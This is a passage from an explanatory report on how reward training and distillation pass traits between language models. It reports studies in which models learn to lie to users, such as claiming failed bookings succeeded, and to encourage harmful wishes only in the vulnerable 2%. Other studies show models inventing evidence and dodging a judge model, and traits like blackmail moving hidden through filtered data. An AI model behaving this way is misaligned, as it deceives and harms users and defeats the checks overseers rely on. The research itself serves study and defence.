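| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But most of the increases are small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine in 1,024 to 13, while its sales barely improved. That suggests fine-tuning may have made the model less accurate for reasons unrelated to winning customers. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help show whether the increase came from training for sales or from fine-tuning in general.

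The study's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point sales gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of a biography. The trained models again won more often. Misleading sales pitches increased by an average of 18%, but election disinformation didn't change on average. Populist rhetoric, such as warnings about an enemy attacking the constitution, increased most consistently, in every election run with both audiences.

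Only one test used real people. They compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very close to the result with simulated customers. This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can predict what real ones find appealing. It doesn't show that people preferred those descriptions because of the deceptive claims, and nobody in the test bought a product and found out that a claim was false.

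Developers can restrict this kind of training when customers do it through the developer's own service. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election messages, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### When only a few users can be misled

A model trained on user feedback can get higher ratings by misleading only some of its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. Users gave worse ratings when the model reported the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had worked.

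In another task, users talked about harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% preferred to be encouraged in the harmful wish. The model learned to recognise this 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. This gets better ratings overall than treating everyone alike, because the model keeps the approval of the other 98%.

Ordinary checks can easily miss such a habit. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no users from the 2%. The trained models also scored little worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

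Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk people out of their trips. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

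Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to rate harmful replies highly, and they admit that one of their other tasks was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

Later work with newer models also found that rewards for influencing people can increase deception. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played a juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended on how much it raised the juror's stated probability of convicting. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify.

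When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, training increased the smaller prosecutor's average effect from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't practised in training. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with higher conviction probabilities, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion.

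As training went on, the models became worse at recognising when their own claims had no basis in the evidence, so some of the claims they made up were not deliberate lies. A new model that picked up this habit from its training data might therefore make more mistakes rather than knowingly deceive.

The effect can also be much smaller. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model had a deception rate of 21% before training. Training aimed at business goals raised this to between 23% and 25%, while training aimed at honesty lowered it to 17% or 18%.

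### Habits that accompany good answers

The Price equation for RL implies that training on user approval can also give a model habits users never wanted. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that a choice between two answers shows which one people prefer, but not why. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, training will reinforce the promotion too.

Composer's unnecessary questions were a by-product of its reward. If callers like the patience of Larkline's agent, their approval could likewise reinforce its steering. If varied training favours habits that work across environments, it also favours flattery, because agreeing with people can please them almost anywhere.

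### Whether later or expert feedback helps

One reply to these findings is that quick reactions are the problem, and that developers should reward what people think once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with shopping assistants. Each assistant knew the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. When rewarded for customers' satisfaction at the end of the chat, the models learned to claim that products met the customer's needs when they didn't. Simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their purchases got worse.

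For other models, customers gave ratings only after learning whether the purchase met their needs. Here too, a model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The delay made it harder to earn a good rating by praising a bad product, because the customer would find out. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 real people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
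|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

A trial that asked people only right after the chat would have found the two assistants about equally good. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o had the same weakness. However, the participants in this study didn't spend their own money and chose from a few set questions with prepared answers, so the benefit in a real shop could be smaller.

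Waiting longer doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong outcome. Larkline's retention figures and the completed sales in *SalesLoop*, for example, don't show whether customers were satisfied. Long delays also make it harder to work out which reply led to the outcome. Han and colleagues warn that retention can be much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than hearts are.

Expert judgement is another possible counterweight. In Meta's trial, which also used paid annotators' judgements, the chatbot lost little helpfulness and didn't repeat its goodbyes when hearts had a low weight. Williams and colleagues argue that paid evaluators can be misled too, but that a model usually has no information about the person who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. A user's own messages, however, may reveal that the user is easy to mislead.

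Penalising dishonest tactics also helped in the courtroom experiment. It cut their number by more than half, though the models then became only about a quarter more persuasive than at the start. Results improved when the models first trained on examples of honest persuasion by a stronger model. Without penalties, the benefit of these examples faded as training continued, and teaching the models to recognise invented claims hardly reduced their use of misaligned tactics.

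The penalties worked better against pressure, such as insisting that the juror change its mind, than against distorting the facts. Wei and colleagues also used the same model to play the juror, impose the penalties and count dishonest tactics afterwards. The prosecutors may therefore have learned partly to avoid detection by that model, as the booking assistant did when it switched from lying to discouraging the trip.

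To apply the lesson from the shopping experiment, Larkline's developer could ask callers three months later whether they were glad they kept their subscriptions. The developer would need Larkline's help to reach them, and Larkline might not want to know the answer.

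## Experiments on training with model-written text

Rewards strengthen habits that a model already shows in its own attempts. A developer can also pass habits from one model to another without rewards, by training the second model on text the first one wrote. Researchers can study this in controlled experiments because they choose the first model's traits and can check what its text contains.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities or from its words

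Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In distillation, a developer can train the student model to match the teacher model's probabilities (soft labels) or train it only on text the teacher wrote (hard labels).

Suppose a caller asks to cancel. The teacher starts its reply with "Before" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, while the student does so 10% and 90% of the time. With soft labels, training reduces a measure of this mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

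KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. In the example, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9), or about 1.03. It is zero when the probabilities match. Some methods use the reverse KL, which swaps p and q and so gives more weight to tokens the student would choose.

With hard labels, the loss for each token the teacher wrote is −ln(q). A reply that starts with "Before" gives a loss of 2.30 on that token, and one that starts with "Sure" gives 0.11. Over many replies the average is 1.64, which is the KL divergence of 1.03 plus a constant of 0.61 that depends only on the teacher. Both losses therefore push the student towards the same probabilities in the long run. But each written reply shows only one of the teacher's possible replies, so the student needs more text to learn those probabilities.

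Tang, Anand and Paulo tested both methods on small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) and found that soft labels passed on a preference in fewer training steps. The student model wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and the teacher model supplied its probabilities at each position. Developers increasingly use this method, called on-policy distillation, in post-training. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, transferred about 90% as much of the preference as 20,000 texts did.

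A teacher model's output probabilities can also pass on a trait that the student's training text never mentions. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to favour bears. The researchers screened the training text for bears and related words, but the teacher still gave those words a higher probability than an ordinary model would. When the researchers left 43 animal names out of the loss, the transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear. A developer can use these probabilities when it distils its own older model, while an outsider usually sees only the text.

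### How an application's records become synthetic data

To turn an application's records into synthetic data, a developer needs situations, a model to write the answers and a filter, and must decide how much of the result to use. For Zed's edit-prediction model, users supplied the situations and Claude wrote the answers. If Larkline's developer did the same with its calls, the new model would learn from whichever model wrote the replies.

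Filters usually check the format and correctness of each answer, and often use another model to look for unwanted content. The developer then mixes what remains with other data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in detail. The researchers had six models write about 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts either well or badly. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The researchers then added about 5 billion tokens of either the good or the bad examples to 500 billion tokens of web text, so the synthetic documents made up about 1% of the mix.

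The share of model-written text can be far higher in post-training. Gilestro cites documented cases in which models wrote more than 98% of the data that developers used for alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named owls more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

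*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but much less reliable in open ones. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it only when the teacher preferred one of a few animals, including cats and pandas.

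Transfer through numbers largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If the two models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights.

In a toy version, a small network learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has three extra outputs that mean nothing. A student network with the same starting weights as the first is trained only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits without ever seeing one. The same weights produce the digit answers and the meaningless outputs, so learning to match the meaningless outputs also brings the student's digit answers closer to the first network's.

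In language models, Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity, and the student learns a similar shift because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the behaviour. When the researchers instead removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the lists, the student picked up almost none of the behaviour. The same shift represents something different in a different base model, which would explain why the trait does not transfer to one.

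These results suggest that if a developer updates its current model with text written by Larkline's agent, which runs on that same model, the model might pick up the agent's traits even from replies about opening hours. A successor trained from new starting weights should mainly learn what is explicit in the text.

Grok 4.6 probably met the condition for hidden transfer, since it apparently started from Grok 4.5's weights and trained on some demonstrations that Grok 4.5 wrote. GPT-6 Astra was trained on older models' text but did not start from their weights, so by this rule it should have picked up their visible habits but few of their hidden ones.

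### Whether the rule holds up

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank determines how many independent directions it can change. In their tests, the effect peaked at medium ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Developers often train all the weights, so this would have made the effect much less relevant to them.

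In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that comparison. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. With the rate tuned separately, a student with the lowest rank named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

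More data removed most of this difference. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly with 500,000 different lists, but much less strongly when 10,000 lists were repeated up to 40 times. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set of lists, but that learning the shared pattern is simpler when the set is large. A developer with millions of examples from one model can't rely on full fine-tuning to keep out that model's preferences, though no real training set consists only of lists from a model that prefers cats.

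The larger tests also weaken Blank and colleagues' explanation for why rabbits and frogs didn't transfer in their experiments, which was that neither animal had an effective steering vector. Feng and colleagues got both to transfer strongly at the lowest rank, using the same model.

More data also makes a transferred trait more specific. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each teacher a preference for one of 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, a student of a tiger-loving teacher might come to prefer lions, and the teacher's animal gained more than any other in only two of the 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, it did so in 14. A small trial could therefore miss a trait that appears when the developer trains on the full dataset.

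Dong and colleagues also tested a harmful trait by instructing another teacher to be evil and training students on the numbers it generated. Human judges rated 38% of answers from a student trained on 40,000 examples as unsafe, compared with 3.3% for a control. The researchers describe their experiments as controlled probes, not reproductions of industrial training.

A student model picks up its teacher's preferences much more readily when the two share a base model, but a shared base is not strictly required. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million lists, written by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers.

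Tang and colleagues tested different meanings of "the same model" by using models that differ only in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They trained students on number lists with many different settings. The table gives the number of runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical rise among those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
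|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model. A few pairs without shared weights or data order still showed a much larger rise than the median, up to 61 points. One reason may be that some of the signal is in how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced each list with random numbers that matched only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models in this family remained. In another family, with a billion parameters, only 5% to 36% remained.

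Some traits transfer more readily between model families. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was a different AI, such as GPT or Claude, removed all such names from its output, and trained a Gemma student on the result. With enough data, each of the five identities they tried became the student's top choice.

A hidden trait may also appear only when a model gets certain instructions. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, using an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same instruction, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. Firms write their own instructions, so a trait that a base model learned this way might appear in one firm's product but not in another's.

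Larkline's steering is a conditional trait, because it appears only when someone wants to cancel, and the evidence on whether such traits transfer is mixed. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer destructive actions only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit this preference. Using soft labels and LoRA, Feng and colleagues did transfer a conditional habit, answering in French when a question contained a woman's name. The habit did not transfer when they trained all the weights.

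### What filters miss in ordinary text

Developers train on answers to ordinary questions far more than on random numbers. Such answers can contain more traces of a trait, and a model can pick up the trait from them even if its starting weights differ from those of the model that wrote them.

In Draganov and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a fondness for Catholicism answered everyday questions. Rules and a judge model removed every answer that seemed to refer to Catholicism, but student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the fondness, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the remaining answers. Filtering with a stricter judge roughly halved the transfer in one test, so part of the hidden signal was visible in the text but missed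 by the first judge.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) tested this with traits that public models already have, training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 20,000 ordinary questions from an open training set. The student and teacher came from different model families. In one test, the teacher was a Gemma model that blackmails someone in nearly every run of a contrived office scenario. In another, it was a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

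| Measure | Teacher | Student before training | After training, with related examples deleted | After training, with another model's answers to related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in the scenario | about 100% | 4.7% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| Denial of facts about China | about 44% | about 1% | about 35% | about 5% |

Deleting examples hardly helped. Only four of the 20,000 questions and answers touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, so the student must have picked up the denials from answers about other things. Including questions on the subject and having a different model answer them worked much better. For China, 660 such questions, about 3% of the training set, were enough.

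If the same applied to Larkline, deleting every cancellation call could still leave a developer with a pushy model. The developer would do better to keep the callers' requests and use a model that cancels promptly to write the replies.

Conmy's method costs only about $33 per student before filtering, so it is far from a developer's full training. Some traits also didn't transfer. For example, two smaller students didn't pick up blackmail, though at least one was probably too weak to follow the scenario.

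The test closest to a developer's real data is in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which examines a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no later training. This version blackmailed people in the same scenario and was confused about the date. The researchers traced both traits largely to the model that had written the fine-tuning answers. For each trait, replacing the answers to a small set of questions with another model's answers removed the trait, but deleting those questions did not. Replacing answers had less effect on a third trait, a tendency to express negative emotion.

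This is good evidence that a developer's own models pass on traits that nobody chose. It doesn't concern downstream firms, but if a developer used one of their agents to write fine-tuning answers, the model being trained could pick up the agent's habits in the same way.

The effect of training on model-written text also depends on which model wrote it. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a base model called itself Claude in 2.8% of samples after fine-tuning on human-written answers, and in 53% to 54% after fine-tuning on answers from two Claude models. Fine-tuning on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 did little to make the base model call itself by the name of the model that wrote them.

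### Training each generation on the last one's output

A trait can also weaken when each new model learns from the one before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that in the owl experiment with ten generations of models, the trait dropped sharply at the first step and more slowly afterwards. Students kept an average of 86% of the trait per step in the first five generations and 93% in the next five. A trait that survives the first step may therefore last longer than its early decline suggests.

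Recursive training can also remove ordinary knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues made this widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained each generation of a model on the output of the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations drifted towards the most common outputs, an effect called model collapse.

Few developers would replace all their human data with the last model's output, as that experiment did, though it is often read as a prediction about commercial models. According to Gilestro, even in the 2024 study, keeping 10% of the original data left only minor damage. He also cites work that added each generation's data to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Those models did not collapse, even after ten generations, when real data made up only a tenth of the total.

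Gilestro's own model shows why a small amount of real data can help so much. Let H be the diversity of the real data, meaning the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. If a developer adds m real samples to each generation's much larger set of model output, diversity settles at about:

H × 2m / (2m + 1)

Under one formula, one real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity, ten preserve 95%, and 100 preserve 99.5%. The effect depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the total. An image generator trained only on its own output went from producing 30 kinds of image to one within 15 generations, but it kept all 30 when about 10% of the data was real. Both the formula and the image generator are much simpler than a language model.

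Measures of overall diversity can also miss the loss of rare items, because common items dominate them. To keep rare items, a developer needs real data on the same subject. In Gilestro's simulation, concentrating the real samples on one of ten topics preserved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when he spread the same number over all ten. If contracts keep real service calls out of training, a developer may have plenty of other real text but little that can correct its synthetic phone calls.

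### When users or a checker choose what to keep

Copying from one generation to the next changes traits by chance and through imperfect learning. A trait can spread or disappear as a result, but being useful doesn't make it more likely to spread. In terms of the Price equation, copying alone creates no systematic covariance between a trait and how much its carriers contribute to the next generation.

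Filtering model-written text before training on it can make a habit more common with each new model. Suppose 10% of a model's replies contain a habit, and a checker keeps 60% of the replies with the habit and 40% of those without it. The habit then appears in 14.3% of the kept replies, or 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36). Each round multiplies the odds of the habit by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If every new model copied the kept replies exactly, the habit would reach about 46% after five rounds and 87% after ten.

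A program that tests answers can filter model-written text, and so can a user who keeps some edits and deletes others. Either way, the traits that get a reply kept become more common. Removing wrong answers can slow the decline in quality caused by recursive training, but it can't restore knowledge that no longer appears in any answer. Commercial success matters only if it affects what the developer keeps for training, for example if the developer prefers records from firms whose customers return.

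Selecting training text can give a model a trait that the text's authors never had. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They measure how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" raises a model's probability of giving the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, then train a student model on the pairs with the largest increase. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to select for sycophancy and misaligned behaviour. Every student model tested showed more of the chosen trait than it did after training on randomly selected pairs.

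The researchers chose the pairs deliberately, so these experiments don't show how strong the effect would be if a developer favoured a trait by accident.

Filtering training data for one quality can leave other traits in place. *Imprinting* (2026) trained student models only on correct answers from teacher models with different attitudes to safety, each from a different model family than the student. The students' behaviour still changed. In Dang and colleagues' experiment with agents, an extra filter for destructive content removed only one of 1,200 recorded tasks. Average transfer was 41.8% with the filter and 35.5% without it, though results varied a lot between training runs.

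### Whether pretraining traits survive post-training

A developer could pretrain a new model on a firm's records, but training the model afterward to be a polite assistant might erase what it learned from them.

Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text, one on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary web text plus the synthetic stories, with well-behaved AIs for one model and badly behaved AIs for the other. All four then had the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often they chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving their developers.

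Before post-training, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose misaligned actions 45% of the time, and the model pretrained with good examples added did so 9% of the time. After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The good examples added 1% to the pretraining text, and they still made a large difference after post-training.

The effect of bad examples was less durable. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the increase did last. If this holds for other traits, a model given usage data in mid-training, as SpaceXAI apparently did with Cursor's,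 would be more likely to keep the traits it picks up from that data.

The good examples also lowered the rate on scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, from 40% to 6% before post-training, so the model probably did not simply memorise the answers. But the documents described how AIs behave instead of recording an agent at work, and the test used multiple-choice questions, not real tasks.

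The training was also small by current standards. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on about 27 times as much text. Tice and colleagues' post-training included no RL, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by users rather than the kinds of misalignment tested. Longer and better-targeted post-training might remove more of what a model learned earlier. Post-training can also add new traits, as Gemini's fine-tuning on another model's answers did.

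## Distillation between companies and tests of where a model's data came from

In an experiment, researchers know which model wrote the training text. But when a company trains on a rival's outputs without permission, much of the public evidence consists of accusations, because the rival can see the requests but not what the company did with the answers, and the company has good reasons to keep quiet.

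### What Anthropic has counted

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate figures for each developer. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave newer figures for five companies.

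| Developer | Period (2026) | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Up to February | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | Up to February | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Up to February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
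| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Better answers to its own users' requests |

The totals cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, while Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million if its count covers three full months. An exchange also isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up answers it had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics. Those grades could serve as the reward in RL, so DeepSeek's model could pick up Claude's preferences without being trained on any of Claude's wording.

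Even the smallest of these counts, DeepSeek's February total, is large enough to matter. It is more than seven times the 20,000 answers that were enough to pass on a trait in Conmy's experiment. Anthropic writes that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

Anthropic identified the companies from records of the requests, including metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic can learn from such records who questioned Claude and about what, but not how the answers changed a new model. The September report names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as models that Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning, but includes no test of them.

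### Replies and other evidence

The companies have said little. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report and that DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times about an earlier accusation, made in June, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published.

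China's commerce ministry responded on the industry's behalf, calling the American allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). It also maintains that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The dispute is about permission, since Anthropic doesn't object to distillation itself. Its head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company uses the technique to improve its own models.

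Researchers' descriptions of their own work are better evidence that the practice exists. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a report carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). According to the report, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, had GPT-4o mini translate the answers, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Another team, which included researchers from the food-delivery company Meituan, had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating groups of agents and used the plans to train a smaller model.

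These projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes. People disagree about how much distillation has achieved. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Claims about a particular model need more support than claims about a company. In July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained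 K3 on Fable. According to the report, most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to Claude's Opus models. The report mentions attempts to copy Fable only in Zhipu's case.

### When users' requests go to a rival's model

Some of these campaigns combined distillation with usage data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It makes a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Anthropic says Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but later sent the saved sessions to Claude and trained on the new replies.

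Suppose Larkline had run its agent on Kimi through Moonshot's service. Larkline's instructions and its callers' words could have gone to Claude. Claude would have followed the instructions and steered the callers, and Moonshot could have trained the next Kimi on the result. The steering would have come from Larkline, even though Claude, a rival's model, wrote every sentence.

Larkline's habit could also pass from Claude to another developer's model through resold transcripts. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them through intermediaries, such as apps and routing services that logged their users' traffic. Larkline's contract bars Anthropic from training on Larkline's calls, but it doesn't bind a reseller that relays those calls to Anthropic.

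Training on transcripts sold by resellers comes closest to inheritance from successful firms, because firms that make more calls leave more transcripts to sell. When a copier instead writes its own questions for Claude, it mostly gets Claude's ordinary habits, and no downstream firm's instructions affect the answers.

### How copiers choose a teacher

A company copying another's model could choose the one that sells best or the one that performs best on the task it cares about. These are often the same model. The February campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic work, which Anthropic calls Claude's most differentiated abilities, and coding is also a large market.

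When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A model that has been on sale for a day has almost no sales record, so MiniMax must have chosen it for its expected capabilities rather than its commercial success. The Shanghai researchers also chose models by task, using o1 for difficult answers and the cheaper GPT-4o mini for translation.

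Safeguards also affect which models developers copy. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards interfered, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports a similar shift, with many Chinese developers turning to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI made copying harder.

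Permission to distil a model seems to matter less to copiers. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model explicitly allows distillation, yet copiers went to considerable trouble to use Claude.

*ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade the company's researchers to train on rivals' outputs and accepted that progress would be slower. Models from several smaller Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of copying have since overtaken ByteDance's. That fits the idea that copying helps, but a single company's results have many other causes.

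In terms of the Price equation, a teacher model's weight here depends mainly on its ability and on how easily others can copy it. Sales affect that weight indirectly, if at all. The "parents" are foundation models, not the firms that build on them. If the most easily copied models share some other trait, such as laxer safeguards, that trait could spread along with their abilities.

### A possible chain from Claude to Grok

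The accusation against Moonshot and the earlier cases of Composer and Grok 4.5 suggest a possible line of descent from Anthropic's models to Moonshot's, then Cursor's, then SpaceXAI's.

| Link | Status | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's answers to Kimi K2.5 | Alleged | Whether Moonshot used them for this model |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 and 2.5 | Documented | How much of Kimi's behaviour survived Cursor's training |
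| Composer to Cursor's usage data | Likely | How many of the recorded sessions ran on Composer |
| Cursor's usage data to Grok 4.5 | Documented | Cursor's share of the training text |

The evidence for the first link is the weakest. In its February report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot but doesn't name a Kimi model. The much larger count from September covers only exchanges from May onward. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* dates Composer 2, which ran on Kimi K2.5, to March, so those exchanges came too late to affect this chain.

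No published test has traced a trait along the whole chain. A habit would weaken at almost every step. Suppose Kimi picked up one of Claude's coding habits at half strength, Cursor's training preserved 80% of that, Composer handled 30% of the recorded sessions, and training closed 20% of the gap between Grok's behaviour and the data. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, so a habit that was 40 percentage points more common in Claude would become about one point more common in Grok.

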